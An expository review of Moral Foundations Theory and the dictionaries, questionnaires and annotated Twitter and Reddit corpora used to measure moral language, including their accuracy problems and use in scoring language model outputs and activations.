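# Moral foundations corpora and dictionaries as instruments for studying language models

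## Moral Foundations Theory and the measures built on it

Moral Foundations Theory is a psychological account of why people in every society moralise, and why they moralise about different things. It sorts moral concerns into foundations, which in the original version were Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Purity. Psychologists have built word lists, hand-labelled collections of social media posts, short scenarios and questionnaires to measure these concerns in people and their writing. Researchers now use the same materials to label what language models write and to look for the foundations in the models' internal activations.

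Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004. They compared accounts of virtue from many cultures with evolutionary writing on human and primate social life, and kept the concerns that appeared in both. Graham's (2013) review compares the foundations to the tongue's five kinds of taste receptor, from which people have developed many cuisines. The theory makes four claims. The mind starts with a moral "first draft", organised before experience. Culture then edits the draft. People make moral judgments mostly through quick intuitions, then use reasoning to defend them. There are several foundations because our ancestors faced several recurring social problems.

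| Foundation | Virtue and vice | Ancestral problem | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | care, harm | protecting children | A boy kicks a stray dog for fun. |
| Fairness | fairness, cheating | gaining from two-way partnerships | A runner takes a shortcut through the woods and collects the medal. |
| Loyalty | loyalty, betrayal | holding coalitions together | A player sells her team's tactics to its rivals. |
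| Authority | authority, subversion | getting on within a hierarchy | A recruit laughs at an officer's order. |
| Purity | purity, degradation | avoiding infectious disease | A tourist washes his boots in a church font. |

The foundations' names vary from paper to paper. Before 2012 the theory's developers called them Harm/care, Fairness/reciprocity, Ingroup/loyalty, Authority/respect and Purity/sanctity. Many later papers call the last one Sanctity.

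Each foundation also covers much more than the problem in the third column. Graham separates original triggers from current ones. A child's distress originally triggered Care, and now baby seals and cartoon characters do too. For Purity, the original triggers are waste and diseased people, and the current ones include immigration and sexual conduct. A post labeled Purity can therefore be about food hygiene, chastity or border control. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* that the theory describes moral systems without judging their worth, so a high Authority score does not make a text better or worse.

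### The predicted grouping, the revisions and the rivals

The theory's best-known prediction is that American liberals base their morality mainly on Care and Fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five foundations. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) tested this prediction in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*. They called Care and Fairness "individualizing", because these foundations protect individuals, and Loyalty, Authority and Purity "binding", because these tie people into groups, roles and duties. All four of their studies, which ranged from ratings of moral relevance to word counts in church sermons, supported the prediction.

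*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this grouping holds outside the United States by looking at which foundation scores cluster together in different populations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) In questionnaire data from 262,629 Americans, Care and Fairness formed one cluster and the other three foundations formed a second, with almost no links between the two. The team tested 19 other populations with a new questionnaire and found a single cluster in 16. Ireland and New Zealand had two clusters that roughly resembled the American ones, while in Peru Equality paired with Purity. With about 205 people per country, the study could have missed a weak second cluster, but a split as sharp as the American one would probably have appeared in more than three places. Some researchers have tested whether the same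 two groups appear inside language models. If they do, that structure resembles the one found in American questionnaire-takers, not in people in general.

Two revisions have changed the list of foundations. In 2012, Haidt suggested adding Liberty, with oppression as its vice, as a sixth foundation. The standard questionnaire has no scale for it, so researchers who want to measure it add their own items. For example, *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* adds six items on economic and government liberty and three on lifestyle freedom.

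The other revision split Fairness in two. Critics had complained that the theory ignored concern about inequality and that a single scale blurred two ideas of what is fair. Atari and colleagues define Equality as "intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcome for individuals" and Proportionality as intuitions about people getting rewards in proportion to merit or contribution. Across the 19 populations, the correlation between the two averaged only .21, ranging from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates, which suggests that they are separate concerns. Equality is also associated with the political left and Proportionality with the right. A text with the old Fairness label could therefore express support for equal pay for everyone or for higher pay for those who work harder. "Six foundations" can mean either the original five plus Liberty or the 2023 list, which replaces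 Fairness with Equality and Proportionality and leaves Liberty out.

Purity is the least consistently measured of the six foundations in these data. Tests of whether items work the same way in every country flagged 39.5% of Purity's item intercepts, above the usual limit of 25%, and Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing national averages on it. In the pooled data, the item that people should treat the human body like a temple loaded more strongly on Authority (0.37) than on Purity (0.21), the foundation it was meant to measure.

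Two rival theories would replace the list of foundations. The harm-based or dyadic account, associated with the psychologist Kurt Gray, holds that all moral judgment follows one template, in which an agent intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. On this account, people judge acts that look like pure violations of Purity to be wrong to the extent that they perceive harm in them. Morality as cooperation, developed by the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, holds that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation and derives seven kinds from them: helping kin, loyalty to the group, reciprocity, bravery, deference, fair division and respect for property. The measures cannot by themselves show which account is right, because an instrument with five scales produces five scores in any case.

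### Four kinds of instrument

The original Moral Foundations Dictionary, by Jesse Graham and Haidt, scores a text without anyone having to read it. According to the *other materials* page of the theory's website, it gives the proportions of virtue and vice words for each foundation in any body of text.

An annotated corpus also starts from texts, but people read them and label each one. The labels cover only those texts, so to score a new one, a researcher has to train a classifier on the labels or use an existing classifier and check its accuracy against them.

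Vignettes and questionnaires need a respondent. A vignette is a short scenario in which someone violates one particular foundation, and the respondent judges how wrong the act is or which of two acts is worse. In a self-report questionnaire, the respondent rates general statements about right and wrong, often about their own moral outlook, and the ratings produce one score per foundation.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is the standard example of the last kind. It has 30 scored items in two parts. In one part, people rate from 0 to 5 how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone was harmed" are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the other, they rate their agreement with statements like "respect for authority is something all children need to learn". The 2023 revision has 36 items, drops the relevance format, and asks respondents how well each statement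 describes them.

The relevance ratings are a strange way to test a theory on which judgments come from intuition, because people have little access to what drives their intuitions. Graham and colleagues conceded as much in 2009, when they called such ratings "self-theories about moral judgment". In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023) instead showed people in Britain and the United States pairs of vignettes and asked which act was worse. Liberals and conservatives ranked the acts in much the same order, even at opposite ends of the spectrum. The differences on Care, Loyalty and Authority ran in the direction the theory predicts but explained very little of the variation. When the researchers applied a similar comparison design to the questionnaire's own items, agreement across the political divide fell sharply, so the pairwise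 format cannot account for the agreement on the vignettes. People who disagree about which principles matter may still agree about which acts are bad, and an instrument that asks about principles will miss that agreement.

Researchers have also given the questionnaire to language models. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave each item 50 times to PaLM and versions of GPT-3, all early models, using a fresh prompt each time. They scored the most frequent answer to each item with the key for humans. Without any political prompt, most of the models scored closest to conservative human samples. The scores stayed fairly stable when the team placed unrelated dialogue before the questions.

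A follow-up experiment in the same paper makes it hard to interpret those scores as one would a person's. The researchers wrote prompts that pushed one GPT-3 model towards a high score on a chosen foundation, then had it decide how much to donate to the charity Save the Children. It gave 39% less under the Care prompt than under the Loyalty prompt, whereas one would expect a person who puts Care first to give more to a children's charity. However, each prompt was run only twenty times, and the prompts differed in more than the foundation they targeted.

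Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, use the term "construct equivalence" for the underlying problem of whether a trait means the same thing in a model as in a human. They also warn that test items may have been in a model's training data, so the model may simply reproduce memorised patterns. This is a real concern for a questionnaire that anyone can download.

### Expressing, endorsing and representing

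Take the sentence "Anyone who crosses the picket line is a traitor."

The sentence *expresses* Loyalty at its vice pole, which is a fact about the text. A dictionary can detect this from the word "traitor" and an annotator from the meaning of the whole sentence, and neither method requires knowing who wrote it.

Whether a speaker *endorses* Loyalty is a fact about the speaker. A striker who shouts the sentence at a bus full of replacement workers probably does. A historian who quotes it, a company lawyer who reads it out in court, or a language model that writes it for a character in a film script does not endorse Loyalty just by doing so. Ye and colleagues use psychological terms only for systematic patterns in a model's responses, without making claims about an underlying psychological state. In that sense, a model endorses Loyalty if it sides with group solidarity across many questions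 and phrasings. One sentence of output, or one questionnaire under one prompt, is weak evidence for that.

A model *represents* Loyalty internally if the numbers it computes while reading the sentence encode that loyalty is at stake, in a way that distinguishes the sentence from ones about cruelty or dirt. A model probably needs a representation like this to translate the sentence into French, but it could have one and still advise a worker to cross the picket line.

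Expression, endorsement and representation can each occur with or without the others, and different instruments address different ones. Dictionaries and corpora provide evidence about what a text expresses. Questionnaires and vignettes provide evidence about what a respondent endorses, or at least what it answers. To study representation, researchers have to examine the model's internal state, usually while it processes texts already sorted using one of the other instruments. Zangari and colleagues report a similar division in research on cultural values, between studies that observe a model's responses and those that observe its internal state.

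### Terms from machine learning

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next token. An **activation** is the vector of numbers, *h*, that the model computes for a token at a given layer.

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations. It learns a weight vector *w* and a constant *b*, and assigns a label such as Loyalty to an activation *h* when *w·h + b* is above zero. The vector *w* defines a direction in activation space, which is called a foundation direction if it separates texts about one foundation from other texts.

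A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that learns to approximate each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set: *h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … Each *d* is a feature's direction and each *f* is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. Researchers hope that a person can tell what a feature represents by reading the texts where it is strong.

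**Steering** means adding a direction *v* to the activations *h* while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h + αv*, where *α* sets the size of the change. This tests whether moving the activations along *v* changes what the model writes, whereas a probe can show that information is present in the activations.

The remaining terms measure how well classifiers, including probes, match human labels. **Precision** is the share of the texts a classifier marks as Purity that annotators also marked as Purity. **Recall** is the share of the texts annotators marked as Purity that the classifier also marks as Purity. **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and ranges from 0 to 1.

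Because most foundations are rare in ordinary text, researchers usually report a classifier's F1 instead of its share of correct answers. Suppose annotators have marked 80 posts out of 1,000 as Purity. A classifier marks 50 posts as Purity and agrees with the annotators on 40 of them. Its precision is 0.80 (40 of 50), its recall is 0.50 (40 of 80) and its F1 is about 0.62. A classifier that never marks anything as Purity would agree with the annotators on 920 of the 1,000 posts, but its recall would be zero.

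## Moral foundations dictionaries and how they score a text

The easiest way to find out which foundations a text expresses is to count words. A researcher lists words for each foundation, and a program counts how many words in the text are on each list. Since 2009, researchers have lengthened the lists, given each word a weight, and tried matching words by similarity of meaning instead of exactly. They now apply the resulting dictionaries to language models' answers, and some use them to check what features inside a model respond to.

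### The 2009 dictionary and MFD 2.0

Graham and Haidt compiled the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues. They looked for words associated with upholding a foundation, such as "safe" and "shield" for Care, and words associated with violating it, such as "kill" and "ravage". *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (2017) reports 324 entries in 11 categories. Each of the five foundations has a virtue category and a vice category, and the eleventh category holds general moral words.

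The standard program for the counting is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which reports the percentage of a text's words that fall on each list:

*score for a list* = 100 × (words in the text that match the list) / (all words in the text)

About half of the entries are stems, which match every word that begins with the same letters. One stem covers "abuse", "abused" and "abuser", but stems also match unrelated words that begin the same way. *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites* (Wang and Inbar, 2020) gives the example of "happ*", which matches both "happy" and "happened". *MoralStrength* (Araque, Gatti and Kalimeri, 2019) found that the MFD's stem for "caste" matches "caster" in "caster sugar" and that its stem for "church" matches "Churchill".

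The lists also differ in length. Araque and colleagues count 16 entries for Care virtue, 45 for Authority virtue and 55 for Purity vice. A text has more chances to match a longer list, so a higher score for Authority than for Care does not show that the text is more concerned with authority. Comparing two texts on the same list is safer.

In MFD 2.0, Jeremy Frimer, Haidt, Graham and two colleagues lengthened the lists from about 32 words each to about 210. Zangari and colleagues give a total of 2,014 words, each on a single list. Some typical entries, from *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025):

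| Foundation | Virtue list | Vice list |
|---|---|---|
| Care | compassion, generosity, pity | harm, threatens, injured |
| Fairness | fairness, justice, equality | |
| Loyalty | loyalty, allegiance, follower | disloyal, treason, enemy |
| Authority | respect, obey, honor | disrespect, disobey, chaos |
| Purity | sacred, wholesome, divine | sin, defiled, contaminate |

To test the new lists, the team asked more than 1,000 people from 58 countries to write essays of about 100 words, each on one of the ten virtues and vices. They then checked whether each essay used more words from the list for its topic, relative to its length, than from any other list. According to Provalis Research's *Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0*, a page by a company that distributes the dictionary, the new, longer lists did better on average than the old ones. The test is fairly easy, because someone told to write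 about loyalty will probably use the word "loyalty". Someone complaining about a friend who moved to a rival firm may not use it.

### eMFD: weights from a crowd

The paper introducing the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD) argues against having experts choose the words. If moral judgment is quick and intuitive, then a few psychologists deliberating over isolated words are a poor guide to what strikes ordinary readers as moral. For the eMFD, 854 Americans were instead recruited online to read news articles. For each article, a reader was randomly assigned one foundation and highlighted the parts of the text that reflected it. Some readers did not finish, and 36,011 highlights from 991 articles remained after data cleaning.

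Each word then received five weights, one per foundation. For a word *w* and the foundation Care:

*p*(*w*, Care) = (times *w* appeared inside a Care highlight) / (times people assigned to Care saw *w*)

*A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (2022) gives the entry for "kill", which has a Care weight of 0.4. This means that people looking for Care highlighted the passage around "kill" 40% of the time. The weight describes how a particular group of readers treated a particular set of news stories. The developers call these weights probabilities, but 0.4 is not the probability that a text containing "kill" expresses Care.

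The team kept a word only if it appeared in at least five highlights for some foundation and the people assigned to each foundation had seen it at least ten times. That left 3,270 words. Different forms of a verb have separate entries, so "bring" and "brought" carry different weights.

Each word also has five sentiment values, which replace virtue and vice lists. The team ran every highlight through VADER, a program that rates the tone of a text from −1 to +1, and averaged the results for each word. For "kill" under Care, the average was −0.69. According to the documentation of the scoring tool, sanlab-ntu's *eMFDscore*, positive values indicate upholding a foundation and negative values indicate violating it. Tone is a poor guide to this, because a sentence like "We condemn this horrific torture" is negative in tone but upholds Care.

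To score a text, the program finds the words that have entries and averages their weights. If *m* words match:

*Care score* = [*p*(*w*₁, Care) + … + *p*(*wₘ*, Care)] / *m*

It does the same for the other four foundations and for the sentiment values, so each text gets ten numbers.

Because the weights come from context, a word can get a high weight just by appearing alongside moral language. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) lists the top-weighted words for each foundation, including "pocket" for Care, "throwing" for Fairness, "wing" for Loyalty and "swamp" for Purity. The articles date from November 2016 to January 2017, just after Donald Trump had campaigned on a promise to "drain the swamp", which probably explains "swamp". The foundations also overlap. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the dictionary's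 strongest words into themes, and its Care themes include "respect" and "honor", both of which MFD 2.0 lists under Authority.

The eMFD's developers scored 1,985 news articles with both the eMFD and MFD 2.0 and correlated the results. The eMFD's Care score correlated .62 with MFD 2.0's Care vice list, but its Loyalty score correlated only .29 with Loyalty virtue and .16 with Loyalty vice. Two papers that report "Loyalty" scores from different dictionaries may therefore be measuring largely different things. The developers also used the dictionaries to predict how often people shared the articles on Facebook. The eMFD did better than the older dictionaries, which explained less than 1% of the variation, but it still explained only 2.9%.

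*The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, by Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025), uses the same crowd method but replaces the foundations with the kinds of cooperation in Oliver Scott Curry's theory. The eMACD did better than earlier dictionaries, including the eMFD, in most of ten analyses of news, journal entries, presidential speeches, social media and films. Curry and two of the eMFD's developers are among the paper's authors. The result is a good reason to try the eMACD, but it does not show that morality is cooperation, since a dictionary may predict better simply because its annotators or source texts were better suited.

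### MoralStrength and DDR

The MFD treats "unkind" and "genocidal" alike if both are on the same list. Araque and colleagues built MoralStrength to record how strongly a word expresses its foundation. They used WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, to expand the MFD to about 1,000 words in their dictionary forms. At least five crowd workers then rated each word from 1 (vice) to 9 (virtue), with 5 as neutral. In the simplest use of MoralStrength, a text's score for a foundation is the average rating of its words that appear in the dictionary for that foundation.

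The raters agreed moderately well about Care words (.65, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly about Fairness words (.17). Agreement on Fairness rose to only .34 after the researchers removed five raters whose answers were inconsistent, such as giving "honest" and "dishonest" the same score. The average ratings still usually matched the MFD's virtue and vice labels. People seem to agree on whether a word describes fairness or unfairness, but not on how strongly it does so.

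Distributed dictionary representation (DDR) drops exact matching. It relies on word vectors, long lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The researcher picks a few seed words for each pole. Wang and Inbar used four, so that Loyalty vice, for example, was "betray", "treason", "disloyal" and "traitor". The program averages the seeds' vectors into one vector *d*, averages the vectors of the words in the text into another vector *t*, and measures the angle between them:

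*DDR score* = (*t* · *d*) / (|*t*| |*d*|)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the text is closer in meaning to the seed words. A text about a "car" can score highly against the seeds "automobile" and "vehicle" without containing either. This helps most with short texts, many of which contain no dictionary words.

Averaging discards word order, so "the king betrayed the people" and "the people betrayed the king" get the same score. Opposites such as "loyal" and "disloyal" also tend to appear in similar sentences, which gives them similar vectors and makes the two poles hard to separate. And because every text gets a score on every foundation, researchers have to choose a threshold above which a foundation counts as present.

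### Scoring a sentence by hand

Take the commandment "Thou shalt not kill."

In MFD 2.0, "kill" is on the Care vice list and the other three words are on no list. One word in four matches, so the sentence scores 25% for Care vice and 0% for the other nine lists.

In the eMFD, "kill" is again the only match, because the other words are too archaic or too common to have entries. Scores are averages over the matched words, so the sentence gets the same values as "kill", with a Care score of 0.40 and a Care sentiment of −0.69. Its scores for the other four foundations are also those of "kill".

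Both dictionaries assign the sentence to the right foundation but the wrong pole. They score a rule against killing as a violation of Care because neither method connects "not" with "kill". The eMFDscore tool also removes very common words, normally including "not", before matching.

Text length affects the two scores differently. Suppose "kill" were the only matching word in a 400-word article. The MFD 2.0 score would drop from 25% to 0.25%, while the eMFD score would stay at 0.40, because the eMFD averages only over words that match. Adding a second matching word with a Care weight of 0.10 would lower the eMFD score to 0.25, even though the article would contain more moral language. A high eMFD score therefore means that the moral words in a text lean towards a foundation, but it gives little indication of how many there are. The tool reports the ratio of moral to non-moral words separately,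 and a study that leaves this ratio out cannot distinguish a text full of moral words from one that contains a single match.

The six-word slogan "Compassion and justice for the injured" matches three lists in MFD 2.0. "Compassion" counts for Care virtue, "justice" for Fairness virtue and "injured" for Care vice, so each list scores 16.7%. The slogan looks half hostile to Care because the word for the people it is meant to help is on the vice list.

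### Where counting goes wrong

MoralStrength also mishandles negation. An online tutorial, *Moral Foundation Dictionary*, shows the program's output for a few test sentences. "My dog is very loyal to me" and a sentence about a cat that "is not loyal" both score 8.875 for Loyalty, close to the virtue end of the scale. "It is not fair! She cheated on the exams" receives the maximum of 9 for Fairness.

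Other errors come from words with a second meaning. MFD 2.0 lists "follower" under Loyalty virtue, which makes sense for a disciple or a soldier. But the social media post "Thanks to my newest follower!" also scores 20% for Loyalty virtue. A language model asked to write marketing posts would score high on Loyalty because of its task.

Refusals are the most awkward model replies to score with a dictionary. Suppose a user asks how to mix two cleaning products and the model replies, "I won't explain that, because the fumes could harm you." One of the reply's ten words, "harm", is on the Care vice list. A model that supplied the recipe without using a moral word would score zero, so the dictionary would score the more protective model as expressing more harm.

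A researcher can avoid that mistake by combining the virtue and vice lists and reporting only how much a text is concerned with Care. The refusal then correctly counts as Care language, but so does "I will harm you", and the combined score no longer shows whether the speaker is for or against harm.

Finally, a moral word can appear in a sentence that makes no moral claim. "The Ministry of Justice has moved to a new building" scores 10% for Fairness virtue. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) describes a collection of texts in which annotators marked passages that use moral values to press a demand. It found many neutral or reporting passages that contained moral vocabulary but had no persuasive purpose. Dictionaries can also miss words that moralise in the right context, such as "guise", which the annotators marked but existing moral dictionaries leave out.

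### Agreement with human labels

These examples don't show how often such errors occur. In *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues tested several methods more broadly, on 35,108 tweets that trained annotators had labelled by foundation. They also used DDR to choose many of the tweets. The table gives F1 scores across the whole collection, with virtue and vice combined.

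| Task | MFD | MFD 2.0 | DDR | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or not | .61 | .66 | .71 | .80 |
| Care | .51 | .56 | .48 | .63 |
| Fairness | .47 | .61 | .62 | .70 |
| Loyalty | .40 | .41 | .36 | .43 |
| Authority | .42 | .40 | .36 | .47 |
| Purity | .30 | .33 | .24 | .41 |

For each method in the first three columns, the researchers trained a classifier on labelled tweets to weigh the dictionary's scores, so these columns do not show how well simple word counting performs. The last column shows a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older kind of neural network that reads words in order and learned directly from the tweets. Dictionaries used without any training may do worse. Wang and Inbar cite an earlier comparison by DDR's developers in which word counts reached a mean F1 of .275 and DDR reached .496.

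Annotators marked about 47% of the tweets as non-moral. If all the rest count as moral, a program that labeled every tweet moral would be right about 53% of the time and miss no moral tweets, for an F1 of about .69. That is higher than both word lists' scores in the first row and nearly as high as DDR's. On Purity, where at most 9% of tweets carry the label, applying the label to every tweet would score only about .16, so the dictionaries' .30 and .33 do reflect some information. Those scores are still too low to justify trusting a Purity label on a single tweet.

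DDR is also better at detecting that a tweet is moral than at identifying which foundation is involved. It outperforms both dictionaries at detecting moral content but does worse than both on Care, Loyalty, Authority and Purity. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that measures closeness in meaning, since all ten sets of seeds are moral words and therefore fairly close in meaning to one another.

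Results depend heavily on the topic. The MFD's F1 for Purity was .54 on tweets about Black Lives Matter but .07 on tweets about the Baltimore protests, where annotators had found Purity in fewer than 70 of 5,593 tweets. The LSTM also scored .07 there. Hoover and colleagues warn that moral language in one setting may not resemble moral language in another, and a chatbot's answers are very different from tweets on any of their seven topics.

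Wang and Inbar report a much higher mean F1, .865, for DDR on a sample of tweets from members of Congress. Araque and colleagues report .876 for MoralStrength on tweets about Hurricane Sandy, compared with .624 for an earlier system. The second figure is suspect. Only 38 of the Sandy tweets in their data were labeled Purity, so the team copied tweets from the rarer class until the classes balanced. Their best classifiers then scored .989 on Purity, the foundation that others had found hardest. If the team copied the tweets before splitting the data into training and test sets, many of the test tweets would also have been in the training set. When the team balanced the classes by discarding tweets instead, the best model's F1 for Purity was .747.

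In the second, more informative version of the experiment, the MFD's counts alone averaged .580 and summary statistics of MoralStrength's ratings averaged .686, so adding strength ratings helped. But a classifier that used all the words in a tweet, with no moral dictionary, averaged .835, and adding MoralStrength's counts raised this only to .843. The dictionary therefore adds very little once a researcher has enough labelled texts to train a classifier.

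### Moral words and moral concerns

Even if a dictionary detected moral language perfectly, it would still be an open question whether people who care about a foundation use more of its words.

The original evidence came from a 2009 study that counted words in sermons, and its results fitted the theory's prediction about liberals and conservatives except on Loyalty. *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?* (Frimer, 2019) reports two large replications in religious settings and six extensions to politics, the media and organisations. On average, 30% of the predicted differences appeared, and the effects were 38 times smaller than in the original study. In the pooled data, conservatives used slightly more Purity words (*r* = .14) and Authority words (*r* = .05), slightly fewer Loyalty words (*r* = −.08), and about as many Care and Fairness words as liberals. The Purity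 correlation, the largest, accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Frimer was not hostile to the method, having led the work on MFD 2.0.

Wang and Inbar note that in Frimer's political texts, including congressional speeches and party platforms, the link between ideology and moral language changed with the dictionary used. They attribute part of this variation to rare words. If a 300-word speech contains three Purity words, removing one entry from the dictionary can cut the speech's score by a third, and whether that entry belongs there is often a matter of taste.

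Using DDR, Wang and Inbar found a pattern that the theory does not predict. In 687,360 tweets from 2016 to 2018, Democrats in Congress used more language from every foundation than Republicans did, including Loyalty, Authority and Purity. In speeches from 1981 to 2017, power predicted moral language better than party did. Whichever party was in the minority in its chamber used more of most kinds of moral language. The main exception was the virtue side of Authority, which the majority party used more. Politicians' moral foundations presumably do not change whenever their party loses an election, so the scores must partly reflect the speaker's situation. For a language model, that situation is the prompt, which can change with every message.

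The eMFD paper reports results closer to what moral foundations theory predicts. In the news articles studied, Breitbart used more Loyalty and Authority language and The Huffington Post used more Care and Fairness language, though the paper describes the differences as slight.

A more direct approach is to compare what people write with what they report caring about. *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (Kennedy et al., 2021) did this with Facebook users' posts and their answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The posts reflected Purity concerns best and Fairness concerns least. This is nearly the reverse of the Twitter results, where Purity was the hardest foundation to detect and Fairness one of the easiest. The two findings are compatible, because religious people may reveal their concern with Purity through many words that express no Purity judgment in any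 single post. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* reports that the Care vice words in MFD 2.0, such as "harm" and "injured", did not significantly correlate with the Care foundation.

### When errors average out

Researchers who count words can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that they usually compare thousands of texts rather than score a single tweet, and over that many texts the accidental errors should cancel out. One writer may use "follower" to mean a disciple and another to mean a subscriber, but neither use changes an average much.

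Averaging over many texts reduces a dictionary's random errors. If the errors are independent from text to text, the error in the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so with 10,000 texts it is a hundredth of what it is with one. A dictionary can therefore detect a modest difference between two large collections even if it is nearly useless for labelling a single answer.

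Averaging fails when the errors are in the same direction. Suppose two language models answer the same 10,000 prompts. The first refuses 10% of them and the second refuses 2%, always with the ten-word refusal about fumes. No other answer contains a Care vice word. The first model's average Care vice score is 1.0% and the second's is 0.2%, so the more cautious model looks five times as focused on harm. More prompts would make the averages more precise but would not remove this error.

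Translation causes the same kind of error. The GDELT Project's *A 3.5 Year 634-Million Article Historical Backfile* applied the eMFD to news in 65 languages after machine-translating the articles into English. Random error hardly matters across 634 million articles, but if the translation software tends to choose "kill" where a human would write "put down", the scores for that language all shift in the same direction. GDELT cautions that the eMFD was not designed or calibrated for translated text. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) instead translated the dictionary to score models' reasoning in several languages, and had native speakers check the doubtful words. Even a perfect translation of "kill" carries a weight produced by American readers of American news.

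A large sample also makes tiny differences statistically significant. Frimer's correlation of .05 for Authority words is reliably above zero but too small to help guess a preacher's politics from a sermon.

As a quick precaution, researchers can check which words produced a difference in scores. Dictionary scores are easy to break down by word, unlike those of a neural network. If two models differ on Care vice but the gap disappears when "harm" is removed from the list, the researcher can read fifty of the sentences containing the word and see whether they are threats, news reports or refusals.

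## How the Twitter and Reddit corpora were built

To measure how often a dictionary is wrong, researchers need texts that people have labelled, usually from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus and the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus. They also use these corpora to train classifiers and to check whether a language model's activations separate the foundations. The team behind each corpus used a word-based score to choose many of the texts to label, which affects almost every number computed from the labels.

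### Seven topics on Twitter

Hoover and colleagues picked seven topics that were likely to attract moral language and popular enough to supply thousands of tweets. They also wanted a political mix, so they included a movement associated with the left, one associated with the right, an election that involved both sides, and a hurricane associated with neither side.

| Topic | Where the tweets came from | Tweets | Nonmoral |
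|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | #AllLivesMatter, #BlueLivesMatter | 4,424 | 39% |
| Black Lives Matter | #BLM, #BlackLivesMatter | 5,257 | 30% |
| Baltimore protests | all tweets from cities with protests over Freddie Gray's death in police custody | 5,593 | 69% |
| 2016 US election | followers of Clinton, Trump and three newspapers | 5,358 | 47% |
| Hurricane Sandy | #HurricaneSandy, #Sandy | 4,591 | 19% |
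| #MeToo | tweets mentioning accounts linked to sexual misconduct allegations | 4,891 | 33% |
| Hate speech | tweets containing words from a hate speech lexicon | 4,961 | 90% |

The last column shows how many tweets at least half of the annotators marked as having no moral content. Some of the variation comes from how the team collected the tweets. Someone who uses #BlackLivesMatter is usually commenting on a moral dispute, while a tweet sent from Baltimore during the week of the protests may be about everyday matters.

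Even in these topics, moral tweets were too rare for a random sample to contain enough of them. The team therefore used DDR to score the tweets in each topic for each of the ten virtues and vices, and took the top 500 for each. They also added 500 tweets whose scores lay within one standard deviation of zero.

That gives 11 × 500 = 5,500 tweets per topic, minus duplicates, because one tweet can be in the top 500 for several virtues and vices. Removing duplicates cut the All Lives Matter set by more than a thousand tweets. The Baltimore set has 5,593 tweets, more than the procedure allows. The extra tweets may come from earlier work, since another team had already used the Baltimore annotations in a study of violent protest.

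### What the annotators did

Thirteen undergraduate research assistants labelled the tweets after repeated training sessions. Each tweet had at least three annotators. Most of the election tweets had four, and most of the Black Lives Matter tweets had five. An annotator could give a tweet any combination of the ten virtue and vice labels, or mark it nonmoral.

The virtue and vice labels are separate because people often express one without the other. The coding guide contrasts two statements about Care: "We must end suffering", which condemns harm, and "We must provide kindness and compassion", which calls for kindness.

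Under the guide, annotators first decide whether a tweet has moral content, then which foundation fits it best, then whether any others apply. All the labels on a tweet count equally. In some of their work, the researchers had asked coders to separate a text's main foundation from its secondary ones, and the coders agreed much less about which foundation was dominant than about which were present.

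Annotators were to rely mainly on what the words signal and to guess at the author's intentions only when they had strong grounds. They still needed common sense. In the guide's example, someone who is going to "MURDER THAT DOG" because it is too cute should not be treated as equivalent to someone with a real wish to see a person killed. Other cases have no clear answer because the annotators usually knew nothing about the author. A tweet that calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible" probably concerns Fairness if a secular liberal wrote it and Purity if a conservative Christian did.

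The guide's sample entry is a line from the Sex Pistols' "Anarchy in the U.K.", labeled with Authority's vice. The label would be the same whether the person who tweeted it wanted to bring down the state or just liked the song.

### What changed on Reddit

Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, took comments from 12 subreddits in three groups: US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. All the comments are in English, including those about France. The team filtered them by date, keyword and the score other users had given them. It trained 27 annotators and chose five as the main ones.

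Among other differences from the Twitter label scheme, the Reddit scheme replaces Fairness with Equality and Proportionality, in line with the 2023 revision of moral foundations theory.

The Reddit scheme drops the Twitter corpus's separate labels for virtue and vice, so "Nurses deserve our kindness" and "He hit her" are both labeled Care. A researcher can use the Reddit corpus to test whether a dictionary or a foundation direction detects Care, but not whether it can tell kindness from cruelty.

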